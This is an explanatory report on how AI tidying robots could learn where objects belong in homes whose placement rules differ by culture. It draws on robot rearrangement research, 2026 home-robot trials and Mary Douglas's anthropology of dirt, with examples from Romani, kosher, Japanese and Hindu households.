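# How AI systems learn where things belong when cultures differ about what is tidy

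## What a tidying robot has to work out

A tidying robot puts the loose objects in a home or an office where they belong. A cleaning robot, which removes dust, crumbs and stains, can work without information about who owns the objects around it. A tidying robot needs that information because where things belong varies between cultures, between neighbouring households and often between two people who share a bedroom. The robot also has to recognise a cup, grip it and open a drawer, but this report is about how an AI system finds out which objects are out of place and where they should go when nobody has written the answer down. Anthropologists have studied the human side of that question since the 1960s, when Mary Douglas popularised the definition of dirt as matter out of place.

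Suppose a robot has an hour to tidy a kitchen. The counter has two identical steel sinks side by side, with a damp cloth hanging over the rim of the right-hand one. A pile of post, some of it open, lies at the end of the table, and three pairs of shoes stand inside the back door. For each object, the robot must work out whether it is out of place, where it goes, and whether the robot may move it.

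The robot has to work out whether the three pairs of shoes by the back door are out of place. They would look the same on camera in a household that keeps its shoes there and in one where the children kicked them off on the way to the fridge and a parent wants them put away.

The difficulty with the cloth is knowing where to put it. This household washes vegetables and dishes in the left basin and soaks its floor cloths in the right one, but a robot can't tell that from the basins themselves. If it puts the cloth in the left basin, the counter will look neater, but in the family's view the robot will have dirtied the place where they wash salad.

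The post is mostly a matter of permission. Some of the letters may be rubbish, and others may be stacked with the most urgent bill on top, a useful order that squaring up or filing the pile would destroy. One unopened envelope is addressed to a lodger. The robot might have excellent evidence that the lodger's letters end up on the desk upstairs, but the lodger might still object to a machine carrying them there. The robot has to work out both where an object belongs and whether it may put it there. These are separate questions, since a cleaner with general permission to move things may have no idea where half of them go.

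### Habits, preferences and norms

A receptacle is any surface or container where someone can put an object. For the grey floor cloth, the receptacles include both basins, the rim it hangs over, the cupboard under the sink and the floor.

A placement rule specifies where an object may or may not be. For example, floor cloths go in the right basin and never in the left. Such a rule may depend on who uses the object, the time of day or what the object has touched. A new floor cloth could lie in the left basin without anyone objecting, but not after it had wiped the floor, even if it looked just as clean.

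A person has a habit when they regularly put something in the same place but nobody minds if it goes elsewhere. For example, the person who mops in this house nearly always hangs the cloth towards the left end of the rim, but no one notices if it hangs at the right end one day.

A preference is one person's ranking of possible placements. The same person would rather dry the cloth on the balcony than over the rim, and likes the cupboard least because the cloth starts to smell there. Someone else in the house may rank the three differently.

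A norm is a placement rule that a group holds its members to, so that breaking it leads to correction, blame or repair. For example, if a guest drops the floor cloth into the left basin, the hosts take it out, explain the rule, perhaps a little sharply, and pour a kettle of boiling water into the basin.

On an ordinary day, the cloth hangs over the right-hand rim whether that is a habit, a preference or a norm. A robot can tell these apart when someone puts the cloth elsewhere and others react, or when someone explains. If it watched this kitchen for a month in which nobody made a mistake, it would have a full record of where the cloth had been but no record of how people react when the cloth is somewhere else. It could then enforce a habit that nobody cares about, or treat a norm as if it were a habit.

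### The rearrangement task

Robotics researchers call the general problem rearrangement. They describe it with a set of objects, a set of receptacles and a target state, which is how the room should look when the robot has finished. The robot moves things until the room matches the target. In the simplest version, someone gives the robot the target, for example as a list of where each object goes or a photograph of the finished room. The task is still hard because the robot must recognise each object, plan its movements and avoid breaking anything, but anyone can check the result by comparing the room with the target.

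A tidying robot isn't told where each object belongs. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) define an arrangement as a set of pairs, each joining an object to the surface it rests on. Their robot receives the current arrangement, which may be empty, and some new objects to put away. It may also receive earlier arrangements made by the same person. It has to use these to work out the finished arrangement the person would want. They rule out detailed instructions because giving them would burden the user, who would have to start again with every new object or new home.

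To test systems, the researchers hired online workers to arrange household objects in mock-ups of a pantry, a fridge, a bathroom cabinet, a dresser or a display shelf. Seventy-two people produced six arrangements each. The researchers then set one arrangement aside as the target, removed some of its objects, and asked each system to put them back, using the same person's other arrangements as a guide. A system does well if it places the objects as that person did. So a target does exist, but the system sees only part of it and has to reconstruct the rest.

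There may also be more than one right answer. In an example from Ramachandruni and Chernova, a user puts a jar of peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions, but ultimately prefers the bottom-left shelf, next to the bread and other sandwich things. A system that took the first shelf it saw as the only correct one would learn a rule the user does not have. Such inconsistency seems to be common, and much of what a robot sees in a home is probably habit or something less regular than habit. Ramachandruni and Chernova compared how real people stocked a fridge with how two invented characters did under fixed rules, such as putting produce on the middle shelf. The real people were less consistent from one occasion to the next.

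In this formulation, the robot receives a set of objects to place, so somebody has already decided that those objects need putting away and that the robot may handle them. Of the three questions, only "where does it go?" remains. The formulation also describes arrangements using only object names and surface positions. These distinguish the left basin from the right one, which their appearance does not, but a pair such as "cloth, right basin" doesn't record what the cloth wiped an hour ago or who will use the basin next. The robot therefore cannot learn a placement rule that depends on either fact from such records, however many arrangements it sees. This simplification is reasonable for stocking a pantry but unsuitable for putting away floor cloths.

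### Priors, rewards and working backwards from behaviour

Since nobody supplies the target, a system has to start from assumptions and revise them. A prior is what the system assumes about placement rules before it has seen the household. A robot might start with the prior that two identical basins side by side are interchangeable, because that was so in most of the kitchens in its training data. The prior matters most in the first hour, when the robot has little else to go on, and its influence should fade as observations come in. The robot can learn that the basins must be kept separate only if its prior gives that rule at least a small chance. If the prior gives the rule no chance, the robot will explain every observation in some other way, however long it watches.

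A reward function is a formula that scores how good each state of the world is. For this kitchen, it might add points for a clear table, subtract a few for shoes in the middle of the floor and subtract many more for a floor cloth in the left basin. The robot compares the states it could bring about and works towards the one with the highest score. If the formula leaves out the basins, a robot that follows it perfectly may still put the floor cloth in the left basin with the salad.

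Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to avoid writing a formula like that for every home, which would be hopeless. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers supply the reward function, and the system finds out by trial and error which actions score well. Inverse reinforcement learning instead works out a person's reward function from their behaviour. Suppose the robot sees someone with a dripping cloth reach across the empty left basin to drop it in the right one. The left basin would have been easier to reach, so the system infers that, for this person, a cloth in the right basin scores higher by enough to outweigh the extra effort.

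The inference assumes that people act at least roughly in line with what they want. The reach across the counter suggests that the person has some reason to use the right basin, but that reason could be a slow drain on the left, a personal whim or a rule that the whole family would defend. Each calls for quite different behaviour from a robot when the right basin is full.

### Home robots in late 2026

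Robots have become much better at the physical work of tidying. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of what robots can do without human control, rates tidying a bedroom as "validated in lab", the middle grade of five and one step below pilot deployment. The main evidence is a system from the company Physical Intelligence that put clothes in laundry baskets and made beds in homes that, according to the company, were not in its training data. It often failed on the first try. The task allows someone to show or tell the robot where each category of item belongs, so the rating measures how well a robot carries out placement rules it has already received.

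Ordinary homes also keep changing. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) contrasts the fixed routes of factories with homes, where the same cup is in the kitchen one day and the bedroom the next. Several companies have put robots in homes anyway. In Shenzhen, a home-cleaning robot now arrives with a professional cleaner, and in one resident's flat it organised scattered shoes, tidied tabletops and cleared toys, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (2026).

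A larger trial was due in Wuhan, where the company behind a humanoid robot called the SeeLight S1 (English-language reports call the company both Hubei Giga World Robot and GigaAI) announced that it would place 100 robots in ordinary households for free. People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reported that the trial would start in the third quarter of 2026 and that the company would choose homes to cover "diverse family structures", which would make the trial unusually informative about how household rules differ. The company also promised that the robot would adjust when people moved the furniture, but a robot can map a room perfectly without learning what its owners allow in it.

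Accounts of the timetable conflict. Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, reported in June that the first 100 robots had already entered household testing, although the demonstration they described took place in a model apartment. Humanoid Guide's *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China*, which draws on the magazine Fast Company, reports that the first 100 are going to GigaAI employees' homes and that free deployments in Wuhan will not start until the first half of 2027. The accounts may differ partly because employees' homes also count as households. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether any ordinary Wuhan family has received a robot under the free trial.

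In San Francisco, the startup Tau Robotics has sold cleaning visits by humanoid robots since the end of July. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) gave the opening price as $30 an hour, for selected applicants, and quoted the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg, who said he would be "very surprised" if the machines did anything close to a useful job. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), which summarises a reporter's experience as a customer, reports that by November Tau had completed a couple of hundred cleanings and was charging $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit. On the reporter's first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. The second went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things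 over. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that the company's website now lists Los Angeles as well.

People steer these robots remotely. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes technicians in virtual-reality goggles who see the client's rooms through the robot's cameras, and quotes Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, as saying that mostly humans directed where to vacuum. Tau has since reported that the robot vacuums and mops without help. For making beds and folding laundry, however, an operator still performs the motions for the robot to copy and decides when to let it act alone. *Humanoid home robots are on the market* (Sandoval, 2026) reports that an employee in a headset also takes over tricky tasks for 1X's home robot, Neo.

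When a robot is controlled remotely, the operator applies their own sense of order to the client's home. From an office, they look at the shoes, the post and the two basins through a pair of cameras and decide what counts as clutter, most likely by the standards of the home they grew up in or the last few they saw. Human cleaners bring their own standards too, but a cleaner who returns every week remembers the client's corrections. If a different operator handles each visit, the client has to repeat those corrections unless someone passes them on.

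Tau has some fixed rules about what its robots may touch. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that they clear light clutter but skip anything involving medication or cash, and that an adult must stay at home throughout. These two exclusions are the same for every client, but they don't cover the lodger's envelope, so the operator would have to ask the adult in the house or guess.

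The operators' choices may also keep influencing the robots after the operators are gone. Tau trains its AI on recordings from its visits, and Koch told CBS News that the robots would first learn to imitate human performance and that the company expected to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. If the recordings include an operator deciding where shoes and letters go, a robot trained on them could start with that operator's sense of order. Tau says its robots can adapt to individual spaces and preferences, but the Scripps News report cited in Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* did not independently evaluate the claim.

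## Dirt and disorder as breaches of a classification

An operator who picks a stranger's shoes off the floor is applying a sense of order learned in another home. The British anthropologist Mary Douglas thought all cleaning depends on such a sense of order. In *Purity and Danger* (1966), she argued that nothing is dirty in itself. An object becomes dirty by breaking a system of classification, so someone who doesn't know the system can't identify the dirt, however closely they look.

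### The argument of *Purity and Danger*

Douglas argued against medical materialism, a term she took from the philosopher William James. Medical materialists explained religious rules as early hygiene. They held, for example, that the ban on pork protected people in hot climates from bad meat, and that washing before meals protected them from plague. Douglas accepted that some rules may have had such benefits, but she did not think a side benefit explained a rule. Maimonides, a twelfth-century physician and rabbi, found health reasons for almost all the biblical food laws, but the ban on pork baffled him, and he resorted to explaining it by the pig's loathsome diet. Leviticus, the biblical book that sets out the ban, mentions neither disease nor the pig's diet.

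She was equally critical of the opposite view, that other people's rules are symbolic while modern Europeans simply kill germs. Scientists worked out how bacteria transmit disease only in the nineteenth century, but people had avoided dirt long before that. She argued that if we take germs and hygiene out of the idea of dirt, we are left with "the old definition of dirt as matter out ...".

That definition implies a set of ordered relations and something that contravenes it, which is why Douglas wrote that where there is dirt there is system. Dirt is whatever people reject as they sort things. Her examples are household things that would be unobjectionable somewhere else. Shoes are not dirty in themselves, but it is dirty to put them on the dining table. Food is not dirty either, but it is dirty to leave cooking utensils in the bedroom or to get food on one's clothes. She also lists bathroom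 equipment in the drawing room, clothes lying on chairs and upstairs things downstairs.

On this view, people who clean and tidy are making their surroundings fit an idea. Douglas remembered a bathroom that someone had made by putting a door at each end of a corridor in an old house. It was spotless, but the gardening tools, books, engraved portrait and row of gumboots were still there from when it was a corridor. Although Douglas was fairly tolerant of disorder, she could not relax in the room. A robot would have had nothing to clean there, but to tidy the room it would have had to know that the corridor was now a bathroom.

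The idea of order that people impose comes partly from their own habits of perception and partly from other people. Drawing on psychology, Douglas argued that we notice what fits the patterns we already have, and tend to ignore or distort what doesn't. A person can revise a private scheme at any time, but shared categories are more rigid, since each member of a group accepts them partly because the others do. Preferences and norms differ in the same way. Someone who likes to dry the floor cloth on the balcony can change their mind tomorrow, but can't single-handedly change the family's rule about the two basins.

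Douglas listed several ways people deal with an anomaly besides treating it as dirt. They may reinterpret it so that it fits, get rid of it, avoid it, declare it dangerous or give it a role in ritual. Some people, for example, get rid of a cock that crows at night by wringing its neck, which preserves the definition of a cock as a bird that crows at dawn. In a home, reinterpretation often takes the least work. A family tired of moving shoes away from the back door may decide that shoes belong there. The shoes are then no longer out of place, and a robot that learned the old rule is wrong about them.

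### A phrase older than Douglas

People often credit Douglas with the phrase "matter out of place", although she called the definition old. Her notes from fieldwork with the Lele people of the Belgian Congo in 1953 attribute it to Lord Chesterfield. Fardon (2013), in *Citations out of place*, considers Lord Palmerston a likelier source of a similar phrase. Palmerston, a future British prime minister, told the Royal Agricultural Society in 1852 that he had heard dirt defined as "nothing but a thing in a wrong place". He wanted farmers to spread town waste on their fields instead of buying Peruvian guano.

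Douglas may have picked the phrase up from William James. Duschinsky (2014), in *Recognising Secular Defilement*, points out that *Purity and Danger* quotes the passage in which James uses it, but stops before James adds that the idea holds only in some circumstances. Palmerston used the phrase to make a point about economic use, since manure is a nuisance in a street and valuable in a field. Douglas's own contribution was to build the phrase into a systematic argument that classifying things produces dirt, in an English dining room as much as in a temple.

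### Misplaced but not dirty

Critics were attacking the definition of dirt as matter in the wrong place a century before *Purity and Danger*. The Spectator's *Respectable Pawnbroking* (1869) joked that the definition would turn a large proportion of civilisation's ingenious appliances into dirt, since the success of a weekly paper called the *Exchange* suggested that they were in the wrong place. In 1875 The Spectator complained that Palmerston had left open the crucial question of which place is the wrong one. Is garden soil worse on a diligent gardener's hands or in the flower bed it came from? Brewer's entry *Dirt*, in the 1895 revision of his *Dictionary of Phrase and Fable*, rejected the definition outright because a diamond lost on a road is in the wrong place but is certainly not dirt.

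The objection applies to Douglas as well. Even if all dirt is matter out of place, it doesn't follow that all matter out of place is dirt. Connor (2011), in *Smear Campaigns*, gives the examples of knives in the fork drawer and a phone in a thief's pocket, and can't see what is dirty about a shower cap on a sofa. A tidying robot needs this distinction because knives among the forks and a floor cloth in the salad basin are both in the wrong place, but the family will just move the knives, whereas they will scald the basin after removing the cloth.

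To work out when misplacement counts as dirt, Connor turns to Douglas's own wording. Douglas wrote that people condemn whatever is likely to confuse or contradict "cherished classifications", and few people cherish the arrangement of a cutlery drawer. Connor admits that this is nearly circular, since we learn which classifications people cherish by seeing which breaches disgust them. Circularity is a serious fault in an explanation, but it matters less in a guide to observation, because the observer still knows to watch how people react when something is in the wrong place.

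*Waste is not “matter out of place”*, an essay by the geographer Max Liboiron in Discard Studies, reserves the word "dirt" for things that threaten an established order and that those in power therefore try to eliminate. Rubbish in a bin is not dirt in this sense. Douglas herself wrote that rubbish on a rubbish heap is not dangerous, because it clearly belongs there. Roadside litter is usually not dirt either, since it is only displaced. Liboiron allows one exception. When disposable cans and bottles were new, they turned up in ditches and cows' stomachs, and public concern threatened the industry that made them until an industry-backed campaign blamed the problem on individuals' bad habits.

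Liboiron is mainly concerned with violence against people whom a society treats as dirt, and the narrower definition suits that subject better than it suits housework. It excludes shoes on a kitchen table, which was Douglas's own example of dirt. According to Duschinsky, Douglas used housework to show that ideas of defilement operate outside religion, where earlier theorists had hardly looked for them.

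In *The politics of purity*, Duschinsky argues that Douglas found a regularity rather than a full explanation. In *Place and Defilement*, Duschinsky and Brown build on the work of the geographer David Sibley to propose an alternative, that people talk of impurity when they believe that a thing or a space has a uniform essential nature and that something foreign has entered it. For instance, people who picture the countryside as unchanging and culturally uniform can come to see outsiders there as a kind of pollution.

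This explanation works well for the two basins. The family thinks of the left one as only for food, so a single floor cloth spoils it, whereas a drawer full of string, batteries and old keys has no purity to lose. But a fork compartment is also uniform, and a knife in it disgusts nobody. Duschinsky and Brown could reply that nobody believes a fork compartment has an essential nature. That is surely right, but an outsider still has to find out which spaces people believe do have one.

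Ownership makes a difference too. Van der Geest (2014), in *Pollution and Purity*, writes that shoes on a table make us really uncomfortable when they are someone else's and right in front of us, because they invade our personal territory. The same shoes on the same table could therefore bother one person and not another.

Duschinsky and Brown report that Douglas herself eventually retracted part of her claim, the idea that impurity arises spontaneously wherever matter is out of place, and urged younger scholars to find out which kinds of classification produce it. None of the proposals so far would let a stranger in a kitchen tell which misplaced objects are dirty without first learning what the household cares about.

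### Dirt as a source of disease

The main rival account explains disgust as a defence against infection. People who felt disgust at excrement and rotting food kept away from them, caught fewer diseases and left more descendants, so disgust spread by natural selection. Valerie Curtis and Adam Biran argued for this view in their 2001 paper *Dirt, Disgust and Disease*. As van der Geest summarises it, their research in five locations identified five sorts of thing that provoke disgust: bodily excretions and body parts, certain animals, spoiled food, certain categories of other people, and breaches of morality. Many of these carry a risk of infection. Faeces transmit more than 20 diseases, and lice, rats and other people's breath are also common sources of infection. On this account dirt is much less relative than Douglas thought, since bad meat can make someone ill wherever it is kept.

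The disease account easily handles the cases that are difficult for Douglas's theory. A shower cap on a sofa, a knife among the forks and a diamond in the road infect nobody, so on this account they have no reason to disgust anyone. It also explains why people so regularly mention excrement and decay when they talk about dirt, which the idea of a broken classification alone does not.

The idea that disgust protects us from infection has more trouble explaining our reaction to gumboots in a clean bathroom or clothes on a chair. Two of Curtis and Biran's own categories are also hard to explain this way. Strangers may bring unfamiliar infections, but a liar is no more contagious than anyone else, so disgust at immoral acts must have spread from its original purpose or come from somewhere else. People also don't always act as if hygiene were their aim. Van der Geest cites research in rural Benin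 that found people saw toilets primarily as status symbols, and a study of two communities in Cameroon where people resisted latrines because latrines conflicted with their idea of cleanliness. Other research found that people behave much less hygienically when nobody is watching, which would be unlikely if they cleaned only to avoid infection.

The anthropologist Marvin Harris offered a different practical explanation, based on ecology. As van der Geest describes it, the ban on pork stopped people from raising pigs where pigs would have damaged the environment. Harris likewise attributed Aztec cannibalism to a shortage of wild animals. Douglas's complaint about medical materialism applies here too, because a rule may have useful effects that played no part in why people adopted it or keep it.

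The practical and symbolic accounts can both be right about the same object. Douglas had no objection to medical explanations as long as they did not exclude others. The family with two basins has a good hygienic reason to keep a dirty floor cloth away from the salad. If someone boils the cloth for ten minutes and the family still won't have it in the left basin, Douglas would say it is still a floor cloth and the left basin is for food. A defender of the disease account could answer that disgust evolved to respond to warning signs, including what we know of an object's past, because our ancestors could not detect bacteria. New shoes straight from the box would be a better test between the two accounts. They have never touched the ground, so it is hard to see what infection someone avoids by keeping them off the dining table.

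### What should be the same everywhere

On Douglas's theory, everyone sorts things, and sorting produces dirt wherever it happens. *The Theory of Dirt*, a summary of her writing on the subject, describes the boundaries as entirely a matter of culture. The anthropologist Adam Kuper, who worked with Douglas, similarly said in an interview for The Open University that what people regard as out of place can vary tremendously between societies. A follower of Douglas would therefore expect every home to have some forbidden placements, though not necessarily the same ones.

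Duschinsky and Brown allow for more variation than this. They follow Sibley in doubting that everyone needs sharply separated categories, and they think the belief in essential natures, on which their own theory rests, varies between cultures and periods. If they are right, households may differ in how much they mind misplacement as well as in what they count as misplaced. A robot that expects a strict system might find one in some homes and almost none in others.

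The disease account makes the more specific prediction that rules keeping excrement, rot and vermin away from food should turn up almost everywhere, while rules with no bearing on infection can vary. Harris's approach predicts similar rules in similar environments. That may help explain why a whole region avoids pork, but it can't explain why two families on the same street disagree about shoes.

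For a robot, the disease account is the most useful source of a prior. In any kitchen, it could reasonably start with the strong assumption that whatever has wiped the floor should stay away from food, and hold its other assumptions more loosely. The evidence for this is indirect, because Curtis and Biran studied what disgusts people rather than where they put things. Even with a perfect theory of disgust, the robot could not predict that a particular family uses the left basin for salad and the right one for floor cloths. The reverse would work just as well, so the robot has to learn the arrangement in that house.

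### Rules that a table of objects and places cannot hold

Discard Studies quotes Douglas's field notes from 1953, in which a child licks a spoon, puts it back in the vegetable dish and is told off for being dirty. The spoon belongs in the dish, but it has now been in the child's mouth. This is contamination, a change in an object's standing caused by what it has touched, whether or not it looks different.

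The most detailed rules of this kind in *Purity and Danger* come from the Havik Brahmins of southern India, whom the anthropologist Edward Harper had studied. The rules upheld a caste hierarchy, and Douglas used them to show how closely ritual purity can resemble hygiene. They also show how many things a rule can depend on:

- **The category of the object.** A Havik could accept a whole coconut from a member of a lower caste, but not a broken one.
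- **The user.** A wife could eat from her husband's leaf plate without defilement, and nobody else could.
- **The occasion.** A man who carried manure in the morning needed only his usual bath before the main meal. If he did it in the afternoon, he was supposed to take another.
- **Past contacts.** Cotton cloth and metal cooking vessels stayed impure after touching something impure. The ground did not pass impurity on, but straw lying on the ground did.

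Pairs of objects and surfaces, like those in Ramachandruni and Chernova's experiments, don't record what the objects or surfaces have touched before. If a robot turned these pairs into a table with a row for every object, a column for every receptacle and a yes or no in each cell, the cell for "floor cloth, left basin" would have no single correct entry.

Adding more columns soon becomes impractical. A table of fifty objects and twenty receptacles has 1,000 cells. If the rules can differ between four people and three occasions, it needs 12,000. If they can also depend on whether the object has touched each of ten things since its last wash, each cell splits into 1,024 possible histories, and the table needs more than 12 million cells. No household will demonstrate more than a tiny fraction of these. The robot would also need to remember what each object has touched, and to know which contacts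 count and what undoes them, such as the family's kettle of boiling water.

People can tell where things belong because they learn a few general distinctions instead of millions of separate cases. Douglas insisted that anyone who interprets another culture's pollution rules piecemeal is bound to fail, and she tried to explain the food laws in Leviticus as a whole. Leviticus forbids the pig, which has a cloven hoof but does not chew the cud, and the camel, the hare and the rock badger, which it describes as chewing the cud without having a cloven hoof. It also forbids water creatures without fins and scales. Douglas proposed that the whole list follows from the principle that an animal is clean if it conforms fully to its class. She also applied this principle to animals not on the list, predicting that if penguins had lived in the Near East, the law would have ruled them unclean as wingless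 birds.

A robot that grasped a household's classification could use it to place an object it had never seen before. It could also settle on a wrong principle that fits most of the examples, as Douglas came to believe she had done. Her explanation of the food laws accounted for most of the animals on the list, but she called it "a major mistake" in her preface to the 2002 edition of *Purity and Danger*.

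## How household rules differ, and along which lines

The kitchen with two basins is invented, but many Romani and Traveller families follow a similar rule, washing their hands in one sink or bowl and their dishes in another. Other households keep meat apart from milk, street dirt off the living-room floor, or one person's leftovers away from everyone else's dinner. These customs differ as much in what people do after a mistake as in what they separate. Some families rinse the object, while others throw it away.

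### Romani and Traveller washing bowls

Traditional Romani culture calls ritual impurity marime, or usually mochadi in England and Wales. It treats the body as pure above the waist and impure below, and objects become pure or impure depending on which half they touch. Strict families wash shirts separately from trousers, skirts and socks, and men's clothes separately from women's. Some who can afford it own four washing machines. A sponge used on the body must never be used on plates. Because hands touch both halves of the body, people don't wash them in the kitchen sink.

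A visitor might see two bowls where one seems enough. If the visitor rinsed their hands in the wrong one, it would be contaminated but look as clean as before. Strict Romani families destroy contaminated clothes and food, however harmless they look. A family that moves into a house where non-Romani people have lived may bleach and repaint the rooms, replace the carpets and curtains, and put in new sinks and toilets. Watching the household would not reveal this contamination, because it happened before the family arrived.

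The anthropologist Judith Okely argued in *The Traveller-Gypsies*, based on her fieldwork in Britain, that Gypsies' pollution beliefs express and reinforce their separation from everyone else. The beliefs also lead Gypsies and non-Gypsies to think each other dirty. In *Judging Dirt!!!*, Tokun (2014) describes reading Okely and imagining a Gypsy family in a restaurant who ignore the cutlery and eat with their hands. Tokun expected to feel disgust, although the family would be avoiding cutlery they considered dirty. Some Romani people do eat with their hands in restaurants, while others bring their own utensils or ask for paper plates.

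Romani communities interpret the rules differently, and some Romani people follow none of them. Housing also affects which rules people follow. One rule forbids a woman to walk in a room above a man. Many Romani families in Eastern Europe dropped it when they moved into apartment blocks, where it is almost impossible to keep.

### Kosher kitchens

Jewish dietary law forbids cooking or eating meat and milk together. Observant households therefore have two sets of pots, plates and cutlery, and often two sinks and two drying racks. Many also have some utensils for food that is neither meat nor dairy, such as bread and vegetables.

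Kosher rules keep meat pans and milk pans apart even when both are clean. Either pan is fine to use until it comes into contact with the other food. A robot that had learned to protect clean things from dirty ones would need a different concept to follow this rule.

A visitor would see two drawers of seemingly duplicate cutlery. Families often buy the sets in different patterns or put coloured tape on the handles, because even people forget which set is which. These visible differences make this one of the easier customs for a machine with a camera, at least when nothing goes wrong.

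Suppose someone stirs a pan of hot milk with a spoon kept for meat. Under the usual rabbinic rule, if the spoon touched hot meat within the past 24 hours, nobody may drink the milk unless its volume is at least 60 times that of the part of the spoon that went in. A spoon that displaces 6 millilitres would need at least 360 millilitres of milk. After 24 hours, the law treats any taste left in the metal as stale, so the family may usually drink the milk, but they must still clean the spoon, leave it unused for a day and plunge it into boiling water. This treatment doesn't work for an earthenware dish because, on the rabbinic view, earthenware never gives up what it has absorbed. If the spoon was clean and both it and the milk were cold, rinsing the spoon is enough.

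In a kosher kitchen, a robot deciding where to put a spoon that has touched milk would have to know how hot the milk was, when someone last used the spoon and what the spoon is made from. The family may not be sure where it belongs either, and might ask a rabbi.

Rules can also depend on the time of year or on who has handled something. For Passover, many families put away their everyday meat and dairy dishes and bring out dishes that have never touched leavened food. Most Orthodox households will not drink uncooked kosher wine that a non-Jew has poured, even though the bottle and its place on the table haven't changed.

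Kosher rules vary among observant families. Many Sephardi households use the same glass dishes for meat and milk, because their authorities hold that glass absorbs nothing. Ashkenazi practice tends to be stricter. Two kosher households in the same building could therefore differ on whether a glass bowl may go in either the meat or the milk cupboard.

### Outdoor dirt in Japanese homes

Most Japanese homes have a *genkan*, an entrance area where people leave their outdoor shoes. It is usually a step lower than the rest of the floor. Many people then put on slippers, which they take off again before walking on tatami, the traditional straw mats. A separate pair of slippers often stays in the toilet room.

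A visitor can see most of the rule here, because the step marks the boundary and the shoes are left on the lower side. Mistakes are also easy to fix. Someone who walks in with shoes on apologises and takes them off, and somebody wipes the floor. A guest who wears the toilet slippers back into the living room will mostly be embarrassed.

The rule about shoes indoors depends more on where the soles have been than on the type of footwear. Japanese schoolchildren wear shoes indoors, but these are special shoes that stay in the building. A robot that learned "no shoes past the step" would be right in most homes but wrong at school. The robot would also have to apply the rule to its own wheels, which would carry dirt onto the mats if it went down into the entrance to straighten the shoes and then came back.

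A home with strict rules about shoes isn't necessarily tidy. Western admirers often picture Japanese houses as nearly empty, and for *The Japanese House*, Daniels visited real homes to find out whether this is a myth. The Japan Society's review of the book describes a chapter that dissects "the stereotype of the minimal Japanese house" and another on people's anxiety about getting rid of the many things they have in storage and on display. An earlier essay by Daniels is titled *The "Untidy" Japanese House*. A robot whose prior for Japanese homes came from photographs in architecture magazines might treat the entrance correctly but wrongly clear away the family's souvenirs.

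Crowded homes are common elsewhere too. Researchers documenting 32 homes in California counted 2,260 visible possessions in three rooms of the first home before giving up.

### Food from someone else's plate

Many Hindus believe that food takes on something of the people who cook it, handle it and eat from it. Food in this state is called *ucchishta* in Sanskrit and *eto* in Bengali. Close relatives may finish one another's leftovers. Other relationships allow this in only one direction, so a servant may eat an employer's leftovers but not the other way round. Where a half-eaten plate of rice belongs therefore depends on who has eaten from it and who might finish it.

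People who have never heard of *ucchishta* also react to saliva according to where it is. Van der Geest points out that saliva is unobjectionable in one's own mouth or a handkerchief but extremely dirty on a table. The Hindu rule also specifies whose saliva is polluting to whom.

Touch can also pass on impurity. In one Bengali version, this happens when two people hold the same object at once or sit on the same mat. To avoid it, a person may put an object on the ground for the other to pick up, or drop it into the other's hand. A tidying robot could easily mistake an object on the ground for clutter and remove it before the other person picks it up.

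Hindus who hold these beliefs see impurity as part of everyday life. People move between being relatively pure and relatively impure, and much of the purification is routine washing. The Romani practice, by contrast, is to destroy contaminated clothes. This difference matters for a robot because one household could fix its mistake by washing an object that another might have to destroy.

### Private rules in France and New Zealand

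People also make placement rules that don't come from religion. *Home sweet messy home* (Dion, Sabri and Guillard, 2014) extended Mary Douglas's work on pollution to tidiness in French homes. According to The New Republic's *Cleaning Your House Could Make You a More Moral Person*, the researchers asked 25 people, in homes ranging from city flats to country houses, to photograph places they considered organised and disorganised. They then discussed the pictures with each person and asked when they could tolerate a mess.

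Some participants sorted their things into finer categories than others. In some homes, all the toys went into one box. In others, each kind of toy had its own box, and some people divided the toys further into sets. If a robot sees a child drop three wooden trains into the same box, the box could be for toys, for trains or for one train set. The robot can't tell which until somebody puts away a doll or a train from another set.

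Douglas argued that pollution rules make sense only as a whole. Within single homes, *Home sweet messy home* describes a looser collection of small practices that "does not necessarily create a hierarchically ordered system". If that is typical, a robot will have trouble working out a household's rule for shoes from its rule for coats. The spice rack and the wardrobe may follow different logics simply because different people set them up in different years.

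The participants were also willing to break their own rules sometimes. When something kept ending up in the wrong place, they either changed the rule or put up with the breach. Dion and her colleagues therefore distinguish disorder, meaning objects that don't fit the household's categories, from pollution, which is disorder that somebody experiences as a problem. A robot that removed all disorder would do a lot of work that nobody wanted.

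One participant felt ashamed when she found that her sister-in-law had tidied her kitchen cupboards, because she took it to mean that her in-laws thought she couldn't run an organised home. Her objection had little to do with where the plates ended up, so even a perfect model of her placement rules would not have predicted it. It is hard to say whether a robot would cause the same shame. One she had bought herself might not, but one her in-laws had given her could cause more than her sister-in-law did.

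In *How mess becomes pollution*, Abarashi (2026) used a similar method to study when people stop tolerating disorder. Twenty-two New Zealanders each took at least ten photographs of their homes, half of tidy spots and half of messy ones, then discussed them in online interviews of 50 to 95 minutes.

The answers often depended on how long an object was likely to stay. Hallie (the names are pseudonyms) disliked the look of some cables, a basket of fruit and a coat on the sofa, but only the coat had to go. The fruit was going to a friend's house, and the cables would stay until she and her partner found a better flat. She did not know whether her partner would remember the coat in ten minutes or in three days. Lesley put up with her partner's paperwork on the table for a couple of days while he was filling it in, then put it away without telling him.

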